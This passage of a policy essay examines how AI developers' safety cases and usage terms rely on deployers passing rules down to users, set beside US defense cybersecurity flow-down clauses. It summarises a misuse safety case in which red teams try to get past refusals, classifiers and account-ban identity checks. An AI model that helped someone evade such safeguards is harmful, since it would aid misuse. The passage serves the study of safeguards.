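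Other developers' frameworks also depend on facts about users. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes three ways to guard against malicious users: the model resists misuse, monitoring catches it, or access goes only to people who will not misuse the model. The third, trust-based access, corresponds to Anthropic's exemptions and needs the same evidence about people. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level. It lists account moderation and user verification among the possible safeguards.

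### A worked safety case and the price of a ban

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is useful here because it sets out every step of its argument, so a reader can find the places where a deployer would matter. Its top claim, C0, is that the AI assistant does not raise a given class of risk above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- **C1:** the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
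- **C2:** the risk stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its own procedures.
- **C3:** the safeguards will remain in place, and keep working, for as long as the assistant is in use.

Under C2, the developer must correct a dangerous deployment within a month, and its tests must overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it. The tests meet this second requirement only if their questions represent what misusers would ask, the safeguards tested are no stronger than the ones in use, and the red team (the people paid to defeat the safeguards) is more capable than a typical novice.

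Clymer and colleagues leave account bans out of the main test because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, and the results become erratic. Instead, the developer lets testers continue, tells them each time they would have lost an account, and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks that stop a banned person from opening a new account. Some ways of getting past these checks are illegal, so experts estimate how much those would help. The developer needs to repeat this second test only when it changes the identity checks.

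The penalty then enters the risk model as time:

p<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the model has answered, *Q* is the number a person can use per day, and *E*(*r*) is the total time spent overcoming safeguards to get *r* requests answered. The term p is the chance that the project succeeds after the time in brackets, with safeguards (post) or without them (pre). With safeguards, a person reaches the same chance of success *E*(*r*) days later than without them.

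Suppose a project needs answers to 60 requests and a person can use three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. Overcoming refusals and classifiers adds 30 days, and the developer bans the person three times before they finish. If getting each new account takes five days, the bans add 15 days, for a total of 65. If 20% of those who start would persist for 50 days but only 15% for 65, the bans reduce the number who get all their answers by a quarter. If getting a new account took only an hour, the bans would have almost no effect on that number.

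The value of a ban therefore depends on the identity check behind it, which a deployer can change. Suppose a software firm builds a public chatbot on the model and lets people register with an email address. The developer has checked the firm's identity but knows nothing about the chatbot's users. It can close the firm's account, which cuts off every customer at once, but the person it wants to stop can register again or move to another firm's chatbot. The five days measured on the developer's own accounts therefore do not apply. To rely on that figure, the safety case would need application conditions requiring the firm to verify each user's identity to the same standard and to block a user promptly when the developer asks.

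C3 has a similar limit. As evidence that the safeguards will stay in place, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's procedural commitments and the judgment that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. That is reasonable for an assistant that the developer runs itself, which is the case they set out to examine. It fails when a partner runs the model in its own environment with its own safeguards, or when the developer has already removed some safeguards for a customer with an exemption.

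Clymer and colleagues also leave open how to handle threats that develop faster than these weeks-long projects. Many of the duties that developers give to deployers are meant to prevent harm that a single answer can cause.

### What the developer learns about a deployer's duties

For high-risk uses, such as medical recommendations, Anthropic requires deployers to have a qualified person review the model's output and to disclose AI's part in it. Anthropic may receive the request and the draft answer, depending on how the deployer buys the model, but it receives nothing about the review, which happens afterwards in the deployer's software or in a clinician's head. The disclosure is easier to check because anyone who uses the product can see whether the notice is there. A developer could have its staff check a sample of its customers' products.

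Databricks, which offers OpenAI's models on its data platform, passes OpenAI's mitigation requirements on to its customers, who are the ones able to carry them out. A customer who accepts the terms promises Databricks that it will comply, but the acceptance does not show whether the customer has built the safeguards or even read the terms.

Developers can also let a deployer attach a code to each request that identifies the end user without naming them. The developer can then link several suspicious requests to one person and ask the deployer to block that person, rather than close the deployer's whole account. Of the duties discussed here, this is the only one the developer can check directly, by seeing whether each request includes a code. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both made the code optional, so a safety argument that relies on it can cover only the requests that include it.

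| Duty left to the deployer | What the developer receives without asking | What would show that the deployer does it |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified person reviews the output | Nothing about the review | Approval records and tests with planted errors |
| The product discloses the use of AI | Nothing, though the notice is visible in the product | Checks of a sample of products |
| The customer of a reseller builds required safeguards | At most, word that the customer accepted the terms | Test results from the customer's product |
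| The deployer sends a code for each end user | The code, if the deployer sends it | A comparison of codes with the deployer's accounts |

A deployer could produce most of the evidence in the right-hand column while running its product, and a developer could ask for it before allowing a high-risk use. For a firm whose software drafts replies to patients, the rule about medical review might be written into a safety case as follows.

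- **Claim:** clinicians miss no more than one in ten of the drafts that contain a dangerous error about medication.
- **Assumption:** a clinician who is qualified to judge the advice reads every draft before the software sends it, and has time to do so.
- **Evidence:** the software cannot send a draft without a named clinician's approval, the hospital keeps the approval records, and clinicians catch enough planted errors in unannounced tests.
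- **Rebuttal:** clinicians who have come to trust the tool may approve drafts unread, the hospital may switch off the approval step when it is busy, and the tests may come from a better-staffed ward than the one in question.

The assumption is the application condition, and the firm and the hospital have to fulfil it between them. The figure of one in ten matches the best that process safety normally allows for a human response. Testing it takes little work. If clinicians catch all of 29 planted errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones and the clinicians do not know they are in a test. If they miss one, it takes 46 tests to support the same claim. (The software must of course hold back a planted draft that a clinician approves.)

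The approval records alone would support much less, because they show only that someone clicked a button. A clinician who approved 40 drafts in ten minutes would still leave a complete set of records. The time between opening and approving a draft would be more informative, and so would the share of drafts that clinicians edit. The second rebuttal needs a different answer, such as a notice to the software firm whenever a hospital changes the setting. To answer the third, the firm would have to run the tests on a range of wards.

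If the evidence holds up and one draft in 1,000 contains such an error, at most about one in 10,000 reaches a patient uncorrected, and a safety case could use that number. With the rule alone, it would have to use the original one in 1,000, unless there was some other reason to think that clinicians were reading the drafts.

The developer would still have to obtain the results. Anthropic could request them from a software firm that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, but the firm can supply the hospital's test results only if its contract with the hospital entitles it to them.

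## What the terms say and whether they survive being passed on

What a software firm has to write into its contract with a hospital depends on the developer's terms.

### What the current policies forbid

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current version of Anthropic's Usage Policy to November 12, 2026. The policy has three parts. The first lists uses prohibited for everyone, such as weapons design, attacks on infrastructure, unauthorized hacking, election deception, covert surveillance and fraud. The second sets the requirements for high-risk uses. The third adds rules for chatbots, products for minors and agents, and makes whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does through its tools.

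OpenAI's policies, in force since November 20, 2026, cover many of the same subjects more briefly. One line deals with weapons of every kind, but several paragraphs forbid customers to use OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them. That restriction applies even if the customer does the work for someone else, hires someone to do it, or supplies the outputs later. OpenAI says a model trained this way can acquire capabilities without the matching safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI's business, and Klyman noted in 2024 that developers use these policies to keep competitors away from their models.

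Both companies make exceptions. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the contract and its safeguards adequate. OpenAI can exempt a particular partner for a particular use. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) keeps existing agreements in force, including any permissions they contain. A customer's terms may therefore differ from the published policy, so a safety case about that customer has to cite the actual contract. Klyman found it unclear how far developers' private contracts with cloud companies and other distributors altered their published policies.

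OpenAI has also changed its policy on approving uses in advance. It once reviewed customers' applications before launch. In October 2022 it stopped making customers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. The November 2026 policy requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. The latter requirement doesn't cover the much larger number of firms that only use a model to power features of their own products.

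### How the terms reach the next party

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* use the same "and its Users" wording as its terms on Amazon's cloud. An earlier version instead required the customer to use "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its users complied, as did the terms for Claude on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024).

The current wording is stricter in one respect, because a customer can lose access over a user's violation however careful the customer has been. But it no longer mentions the customer's efforts to secure compliance. Under Anthropic's old terms, a software firm that had done nothing to secure compliance would have been in breach for that alone. The current terms require the customer to tell its users to check factual statements before relying on them, but they don't require it to tell users about the Usage Policy.

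OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, which a newer version replaced in January 2026, says the customer will not break OpenAI's policies and "will not permit" its end users to do so. If an end user breaks the agreement, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that person's account, and can suspend the account directly if the customer is slow to act. The agreement lets the customer decide how to bind its users.

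OpenAI's rule on synthetic voices is narrower but more explicit. Under the *Service terms* (2026), a customer that generates voices from text descriptions must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not intentionally remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin, and "must require End Users to comply" with the same requirements. The last requirement is a true flow-down clause, and OpenAI could have used the same wording for its whole usage policy.

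Developers also differ on whether they have a direct agreement with the end user. xAI's customer agreement states that supplying its models through a customer's product creates no direct contract between xAI and that product's users. By contrast, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) states that anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4 agrees to the policy.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes the use policy part of the licence and requires licensees to follow it and to keep an attribution notice in every copy they distribute. The agreement exempts people who receive Llama inside a finished product from one section, which in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* contains commercial terms for companies with very large numbers of users. The exemption does not cover the use policy, so Meta appears to regard buyers of finished products as bound by it. A hospital that buys such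 a product may never have seen the licence, and courts would have to decide whether using a product is enough to create a contract.

According to Mintlify's summary of the Llama 2 licence, anyone who passes on the model must include a copy of the agreement. The distributor doesn't have to write the restrictions into its own contract with the next party.

Two other families of licence do require that. The OpenRAIL licences ("open, responsible AI licences") came out of research collaborations, including BigScience, which built the language model BLOOM, and BigCode, which built the programming model StarCoder. Anyone who distributes a model under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence must include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision in the agreement with the recipient, notify later users of them, and hand over a copy of the licence. Google's terms for its open-weight model Gemma 3 contain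 nearly identical duties. Both the OpenRAIL-M licence and the Gemma terms also treat access over the internet as distribution, so a firm can't avoid the duties by keeping the model on its own servers.

| Terms | What must the customer or distributor give the next party? | Must it write the use restrictions into its own contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms | A warning to check factual statements | No |
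| OpenAI, services agreement of May 2025 | No set wording | No, though separate terms require it for synthetic voices |
| Meta, Llama licences | A copy of the licence and an attribution notice | No |
| Google, Gemma 3 terms | A copy of the terms and notice of the restrictions | Yes |
| BigScience, OpenRAIL-M | A copy of the licence and notice of the restrictions | Yes |

The strongest flow-down wording in the table belongs to models that anyone can download. Their developers can't suspend a user who already has the weights, so they depend more on the licence terms. Anthropic and OpenAI can cut off a customer, so they have less need to dictate its contracts. A safety case for a hosted model would therefore put more weight on the power to suspend than on the wording of the customer's contracts.

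Even an accurate copy of the rules goes out of date. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a version that took effect in September 2025, and the company has since replaced it. OpenAI revised its policies in October 2025 and again a year later. Suppose a software firm copied a developer's rules into its hospital contracts in early 2025. The firm's agreement with the developer requires it to follow the current policy, but the hospital has promised to follow the old one. A link to the current policy would solve this, as long as the hospital's contract makes later changes binding and somebody at the hospital reads them.

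### Where two careful readers would disagree

A clause that is passed on intact can still be unclear. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. It describes such terms as often "highly specific yet vague", which forces researchers to guess what a company intended. Deployers have to make the same guesses.

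OpenAI's policy bans tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but it does not define "appropriate". Suppose a firm runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The firm's medical director, a licensed physician, wrote the chatbot's instructions and reads 50 conversations a month. One reader would call that appropriate involvement because the physician shaped every answer, while another would say that no professional was involved in the advice a particular patient received.

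Anthropic's rule is clearer on this point. It requires the professional to review the advice before it reaches the patient, so the same chatbot would be in breach. But the reviewer must "meaningfully review" each recommendation, and the policy doesn't say how much reading that takes. People applying the policy could disagree about whether ten seconds is enough for an experienced nurse checking a two-line draft.

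The exclusions are open to dispute too. Anthropic does not require review when a product helps someone understand advice a qualified person has already given them and adds no new recommendation. If a patient asks whether dizziness is normal with the tablets her doctor prescribed, a software firm could say that the answer merely explains an existing prescription. A stricter reader would point out that the policy counts interpreting a person's symptoms to advise on side effects as a medical recommendation. Both readings are reasonable, and the firm has a commercial reason to prefer the first.

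OpenAI's terms are unclear about whether clinicians may use its products for diagnosis. Its service terms state that its services are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition. Davidson and colleagues pointed out in January 2026 that this was hard to reconcile with the launch of ChatGPT Health. The sentence was still in the service terms in November, alongside terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare. Those terms tell users to exercise professional judgment when making decisions about a patient and not to rely primarily or solely on the output. A hospital lawyer could conclude that clinicians may consult the product about a diagnosis as long as they decide for themselves, while a more cautious colleague could conclude that any diagnostic use is outside the product's intended purpose.

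The wording of flow-down clauses can be ambiguous. If a customer bans a forbidden use in its own terms but never checks for it, one could say that it has permitted nothing, or that it has permitted the use if it could see it in its logs and did not look. OpenAI's rule requiring approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models is also ambiguous. A programming tool that lets users pick a model from a menu and forwards their requests unchanged looks like direct access, but its maker could call the menu a feature of its product.

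Developers have a reason to write broad terms, since a precise list encourages people to look for what it omits. But broad terms weaken the safety case, because the claim that deployers comply has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as a breach. Some of Anthropic's terms are precise enough. For machinery that could injure people, for example, the equipment or a controller independent of the model's output must enforce operating limits such as speed or temperature. An inspector can check whether a deployer has met this contract term, and meeting it puts an engineering control in place.

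### From separate policies to standard clauses

Klyman's comparison from April 2024 shows how widely policies differed at that time. Anthropic's policy named 69 kinds of forbidden use, OpenAI's and Cohere's named 46 each, and those of two smaller companies, Reka and Writer, named 15 and 14. Of the 30 policies compared, 26 explicitly prohibited misinformation and 26 harassment, but only eight mentioned medical advice and seven mentioned weapons. Klyman recorded a prohibition only if the policy used nearly the same words as the category, so a policy that banned all illegal or violent activity might have covered weapons without being counted.

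The newer comparison, by Davidson and colleagues, covers fewer companies and uses 15 broad categories. Anthropic's terms address all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly prohibit weapons development, and every company except DeepSeek has some requirement for high-stakes uses. The ranking partly reflects the method, since the researchers took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, starting with Anthropic's. They also warn that a company can be marked as addressing a category when its provision is thin, as with Google, whose policy covers many subjects but has few specific clauses on each.

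These differences make it harder to pass the terms on. A deployer that uses several developers' models must either give its customers a separate set of rules for each or write one set that satisfies them all. Databricks publishes a table of links to the licences and policies of the models it offers, but says the links are for convenience and customers are responsible for complying. A customer that wants to pass on the rules has to find the right policy and draft its own clause.

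Standard licences reduce this work, and behavioral-use clauses have spread largely through them. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024), McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences with such clauses by the end of 2023. Drawing on interviews, licence texts and adoption data, they argued that too many variants would confuse users and make the licences less effective. They favored a standard set of clauses that could be adapted for fields such as medicine. In 2025 they found behavioral-use clauses in the licences of 12.1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models.

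Standardization helps a lawyer who has read one OpenRAIL licence recognize others, and it lets software detect the clause automatically. It doesn't make anyone's compliance visible, and McDuff and colleagues themselves concluded that tools for tracking adherence are severely lacking. But researchers can check whether the licence is still attached when someone else reuses the model.

### What happens to licences when people reuse models

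Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to measure this, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected metadata on about 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets from Hugging Face, then searched Python code on GitHub for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". To exclude code that merely mentioned a model, they parsed each file for commands that run one. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models.

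Next they identified each repository's licences, and their software checked whether these met the conditions in the licence of the model the repository used. For licences written specifically for machine learning, many of which restrict use, the main condition was that the repository must include the original terms, even if the programmer's own code had a different licence.

Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, 128,568 (35.5%) failed the check. In 84.9% of the failures, a model with a machine-learning licence was in a repository with a permissive licence such as MIT, which allows almost any use. Only 0.4% of the repositories using models with a machine-learning licence had a licence of that type themselves, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences, which require derived works to keep the same terms. The difference may be partly because copyleft is much older and programmers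 know it better.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one treats machine-learning licences. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two existing sets of compatibility rules to the same stage, the failure rates were 1.1% and 3.2%. They argue, fairly, that those rules were designed for ordinary software and overlook the conditions in AI licences. But the 35.5% is mostly a finding about one rule, since the rate would be about 5% without the failures from the dominant pattern.

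Another reason for caution is that the restriction may still apply legally in many of the 128,568 cases. The researchers searched for code that refers to a model by its Hugging Face name, and such code usually downloads the model when it runs. The repository may contain no copy of the model, in which case the MIT licence covers only the programmer's own work. Whoever runs the program gets the model from Hugging Face, which displays the model's licence. But the restriction has become much easier to miss, because a firm that checks only the repository's licence won't see it.

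This objection is weaker when someone modifies a model and publishes the result, because the new model derives directly from the old one. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used Hugging Face's records of which model derives from which to reconstruct family trees among 1.86 million models. They compared the traits of parent and child models, including their stated licences, and found the order that best fitted the direction of the changes. Licences tended to change from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive or copyleft ones. For instance, models under the Llama 3 licence tended to be upstream of models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Laufer and colleagues note that some of these changes depart from the parent model's terms, and suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply.

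Model cards also grew shorter further down the family tree and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. A warning that the first developer put only in the model card could therefore also be lost.

Even if few developers drop a clause, the losses add up over a long chain of derived models. Laufer and colleagues describe a family descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 that has 147 members over five generations. A clause in the original licence of such a family would have to be passed on at least four times to reach the youngest models. If nine in ten developers kept the clause each time, it would reach only about two-thirds of them.

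Both studies rely at least partly on the licence label that a developer chose on Hugging Face, and a label can be wrong. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked the files themselves. They traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, then examined the 28,724 in which all three had permissive labels (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). These licences allow nearly any use but require people to keep the licence text and the copyright notice.

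Of the models labelled permissive, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications on GitHub, 74.2% included both for their own code. But among applications using a model that came with complete licensing documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice.

The audit did not cover behavioral-use licences, so its percentages don't apply to Llama or OpenRAIL. It is relevant because preserving a notice is about the simplest duty a licence can impose. It costs nothing, restricts nobody's business, and can be fulfilled by copying a file. If programmers rarely do that, a safety case should not assume without evidence that they will copy a page of prohibitions. Some of the missing notices may again be harmless, where an application downloads the model rather than distributing it.

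These figures don't measure how often models are misused. A student who publishes a recipe translator built on Llama under an MIT licence may have dropped Meta's terms, but has not used the model for anything Meta forbids. A fraudster can keep every licence file in place and still defraud people. A safety case can therefore use the studies as evidence of whether a term reaches the party concerned, but not to estimate how often that party would have obeyed it.

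The three studies also provide little evidence about the hospital, because they draw on public model pages or public code, and a contract between a software firm and a hospital is private. Jewitt and colleagues looked briefly at repositories that use proprietary models through a paid service, and found that 81.5% had permissive licences. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a licence for the code doesn't give anyone access to the model. Someone who copies the code still has to accept terms to get an account with the developer or a reseller.

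For commercial products, the developer would have to read the contracts. Anthropic could use its right to request information to ask a firm for the terms it gives its hospital customers, which seems a modest request. A lawyer could quickly tell whether the restrictions are in those terms, whether they bind the hospital's staff, and which year's policy they came from.

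## Cybersecurity flow-down clauses in US defense contracting

Finding the right clause in a hospital's contract would not show that the hospital follows it. The US Department of Defense has faced this problem on a much larger scale. It gives contractors sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, which they share with their own suppliers. A flow-down clause is supposed to protect that information at every tier. The government can inspect contractors, and contractors that misreport their security may have to pay heavily. But after many years of using the clause, it is still unsettled how the department should check whether suppliers comply.

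### The clause and the 110 requirements

*252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) is a clause in the DFARS, the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. It requires contractors that hold covered information to meet the NIST SP 800-171 security standard. Contractors must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case investigators want them. They must also include the clause in every subcontract that involves the information, "without alteration, except to identify the parties".

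The text that contractors must copy into their subcontracts includes the paragraph on subcontracts, so each subcontractor must also copy it into contracts with its own suppliers. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, mostly choose how to bind their users.

The standard contains 110 requirements, such as limiting who can open a file and asking for a second proof of identity besides a password. A contractor that wants to use a different measure can ask the department's chief information officer (CIO) to accept it as "equally effective". Anthropic applied a similar test to customers with reduced safeguards, but it judged its own substitutes, whereas the department judges the contractor's as the customer whose information is at stake.

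The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* starts each contractor at 110 points and deducts 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on the requirement's importance. The deductions can total 313, so the lowest possible score is −203. A contractor that misses ten one-point requirements scores 100, while one that misses ten five-point requirements scores 60.

### One drawing and four contracts

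Suppose the department gives an aircraft maker a drawing of a landing-gear part. The aircraft maker is the prime contractor, the only firm in this chain that contracts directly with the department. It hires a landing-gear firm, which hires a machine shop, which sends the machined parts and the drawing to a plating shop, the third-tier supplier.

For example, the prime contractor accepts the requirement for a second proof of identity by signing its contract with the department. It copies the clause into its contract with the landing-gear firm, which copies it for the machine shop, which copies it for the plating shop. If all of them do so, the plating shop has promised the machine shop that nobody will open the drawing on its network with a password alone.

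Each firm must also decide whether the information it passes on still needs protection. If the machine shop copies a few dimensions onto an unmarked sheet, the plating shop may not realize that the clause applies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reports contractors' complaints that the department marks sensitive information inconsistently.

The plating shop then scores itself and enters the result in a department database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. Under the Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *252.204–7020* (2021), department staff could see the scores, while a firm's representatives could see only their own firm's. The department has since reorganized these rules, but a prime contractor still cannot look up its suppliers' results. The machine shop has to ask the plating shop for its score, and the aircraft maker has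 to send its request through two other firms. The department can look up the score, but it has no contract with the plating shop and may not know that the shop has the drawing.

A prime contractor may use the Defense Department's scoring method to assess its subcontractors, but it is not required to. A prime with hundreds of suppliers has an obvious reason to accept a signed statement from each one instead.

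A plating shop that discovers an intrusion reports it directly to the Department of Defense and gives its customer, the machine shop, only the report's number. This is sensible because a supplier might hesitate to describe its failings to a customer, and each firm in between could delay the report, but it depends on the plating shop noticing the intrusion.

### What auditors found

The clause gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement the standard. The Secretary of Defense then asked for an audit, which the DoD Office of Inspector General published in July 2019 as *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). According to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by the defense industry association NDIA, the auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million but could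 evaluate only nine. Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018.

The nine contractors did not consistently implement required measures such as the second proof of identity. The trade publication Inside Defense emphasized the audit's finding that the military services and defense agencies had no process for verifying contractors' security. The department had therefore put detailed requirements in its contracts without a way to check whether contractors met them. A federal database of inspectors' reports lists two of the audit's recommendations as open.

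Nine contractors are too few to give a failure rate for the industry, but later audits found similar problems. Inside Defense reported that one audit of ten academic and research contractors found them failing to protect controlled information on their networks. In November 2023 the Inspector General reviewed five audits since 2018 and listed recurring weaknesses, including poor passwords and accounts left open after long inactivity.

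These audits mostly concern firms that deal directly with the department. Evidence about lower tiers is much thinner, and most of the recent figures come from companies that sell compliance services. Two of these vendors, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, published surveys in August 2026. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes their results as consistent, with contractors growing more confident of their compliance while their ability to demonstrate it lagged. Vendors profit from such a finding, so a safety case should give it little weight. The department is better placed to study the lower tiers because it holds the scores, but two settlements show that the scores alone would not be enough.

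### Two wrong scores

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, indicating that it had not met requirements worth 6 of the 313 points. In July 2022, a consultant hired by the company put the score at −142, which meant the unmet requirements were worth 252 points. MORSECORP did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

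In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million in a settlement in which it admitted these facts. The company also admitted using an outside email provider without making sure that the provider met the government's security requirements. The clause explicitly says that a contractor that stores protected information with a cloud provider must "require and ensure" adequate security there. MORSECORP had therefore misreported its own compliance and also failed to pass the security requirements on to its provider.

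The second company, LOGZONE of Alabama, had two Navy contracts. Bright Defense's *CMMC Phase 2 Certification Rollout Suspended* (2026), a compliance vendor's account based on government documents, says LOGZONE reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. A government assessment completed in February 2024 gave it −170, so the department had held a score 280 points too high for more than two years. In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, with no finding of liability.

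Both settlements arose under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share. In September 2026 a former employee's suit led to a settlement with Honeywell Aerospace, and the employee will receive about 18% of the money.

| Company | Settled | Amount | Score reported | Score found |
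|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | 104 | −142 |
| Raytheon companies and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | – | – |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | 110 | −170 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | – | – |

These cases show that a self-reported score can be wrong by most of the possible range for years, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often contractors misreport. The Act also gives employees a strong incentive to report false scores, which may improve honesty well beyond the firms that settle. But an employee has to know that a score is false, and in a small firm the only person who could know may be the one who entered it.

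### A subcontractor with one IT employee

A small engineering firm in Australia is a better example of the lower tiers. In October 2017, Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, told a Sydney conference that an intruder had copied about 30 gigabytes of data from the firm. The files concerned the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport, a guided-bomb kit and several Australian naval vessels. The government called the data commercially sensitive but unclassified, the same broad category that the American clause protects.

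The firm had about 50 employees, and all its IT was run by one person who had been in the job for nine months. The firm did not update its software regularly, and some of its internet-facing services still had default passwords. The intruder had access from at least July 2016. The agency learned of the intrusion in November from a partner organization rather than from the firm.

A duty to report within 72 hours would have made no difference during those four months, because the 72 hours begin only when the supplier discovers the incident. The firm's formal approval to handle data covered by US arms-export rules did not help either. Clarke said that applications for this approval usually ran to two or three pages and asked only basic questions about security. He concluded that Australian defense contracts should specify the required security measures in more detail.

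More detailed contracts would have told the firm what to do, but one overworked employee might still not have done it. Clarke did not name the firm, so outsiders cannot tell whether its customers had passed down any security terms. The case is therefore better evidence of what a small supplier can manage under such clauses than of whether the clauses reach the bottom of a supply chain.

### From self-assessment to certification

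By 2019 the department had decided that it could not rely on contractors' own claims of compliance. Summit 7's *DFARS 7997 (7020)*, a guide from another compliance vendor, explains that the original clause had no way to verify compliance. In 2020 the department added the scoring rules and a first version of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC adds few security requirements for most firms. Its main purpose is to make them prove, before they win a contract, that they meet the existing ones.

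Level 1 covers basic contract information and requires a yearly self-assessment against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers controlled information, such as the landing-gear drawing, and uses the 110 requirements. Level 3 adds a government assessment for the most sensitive work. According to the accounting firm BDO's guide *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, a firm can obtain conditional Level 2 status with a score of 88, but it then has 180 days to close the gaps.

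After a redesign in 2021 and several years of rulemaking, the department began phasing in the scheme on November 10, 2025. According to Steptoe's *Department of War Pauses CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026), Phase I relied on self-assessments affirmed by a senior company official. Phase II, due on November 10, 2026, would have required many firms with controlled information to pass an assessment by an accredited outside organization.

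An outside assessor can catch dishonest scores as well as mistakes, since a small firm may believe it has met a requirement that it has misunderstood. Certification would also make the supply chain less dependent on each buyer's diligence, because a machine shop could ask a plating shop for a certificate instead of trying to judge its network. But a certificate reflects the firm's security at the time of the assessment, and Level 2 status lasts three years with only a yearly affirmation.

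Outside assessors also need oversight, and the Defense Department's Inspector General reported in January 2025 that the department had not effectively implemented its process for authorizing them. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the department lacked adequate measures of whether the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program was achieving its purpose. Counting certified firms would not be enough to tell whether intruders were stealing less information.

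### Why the department suspended Phase II

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase II of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due. A memorandum quoted in Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026) called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly.

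Small firms objected mainly to the cost. Bright Defense reports the department's earlier estimate that one cycle of assessment and affirmations would cost a small firm nearly $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000. The estimate left out the cost of the security measures themselves. Kirsten Davies, the department's CIO, later said that small businesses spend $250,000 to $500,000 on average over three years to qualify for contracts. A plating shop that earns little from defense work may be better off giving it up. The department says suppliers are leaving for this reason but has published no count of them.

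Assessors were also scarce. Davies said that only about 100 were available, while more than 100,000 firms still needed an outside assessment. If each assessor completed one assessment a week, the backlog would take roughly 20 years to clear, but every firm needs a new assessment after three years. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), a submission from an association of government suppliers, supported the pause and argued that the shortage was driving up prices.

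Davies also objected that a company can pass a check at one moment without being secure. She told a conference in September that CMMC focuses on data and ignores the machinery on suppliers' production lines. More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments favored the pause, according to DefenseScoop, but many respondents would have had to pay for certification.

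Defenders of the scheme have interests of their own. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that self-attestation had failed and could not replace outside verification. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former CIO of the department, also argued against loosening the standard. The evidence supports the defenders' view that self-reports are unreliable, but it does not show that every supplier needs a $105,000 assessment. The critics are also right that the scheme could not have met its own deadline.

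The department seems unsure about self-assessment. It was making self-assessment its normal method of checking contractors when it asked industry whether self-assessments improve cybersecurity in practice, one of several questions listed by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

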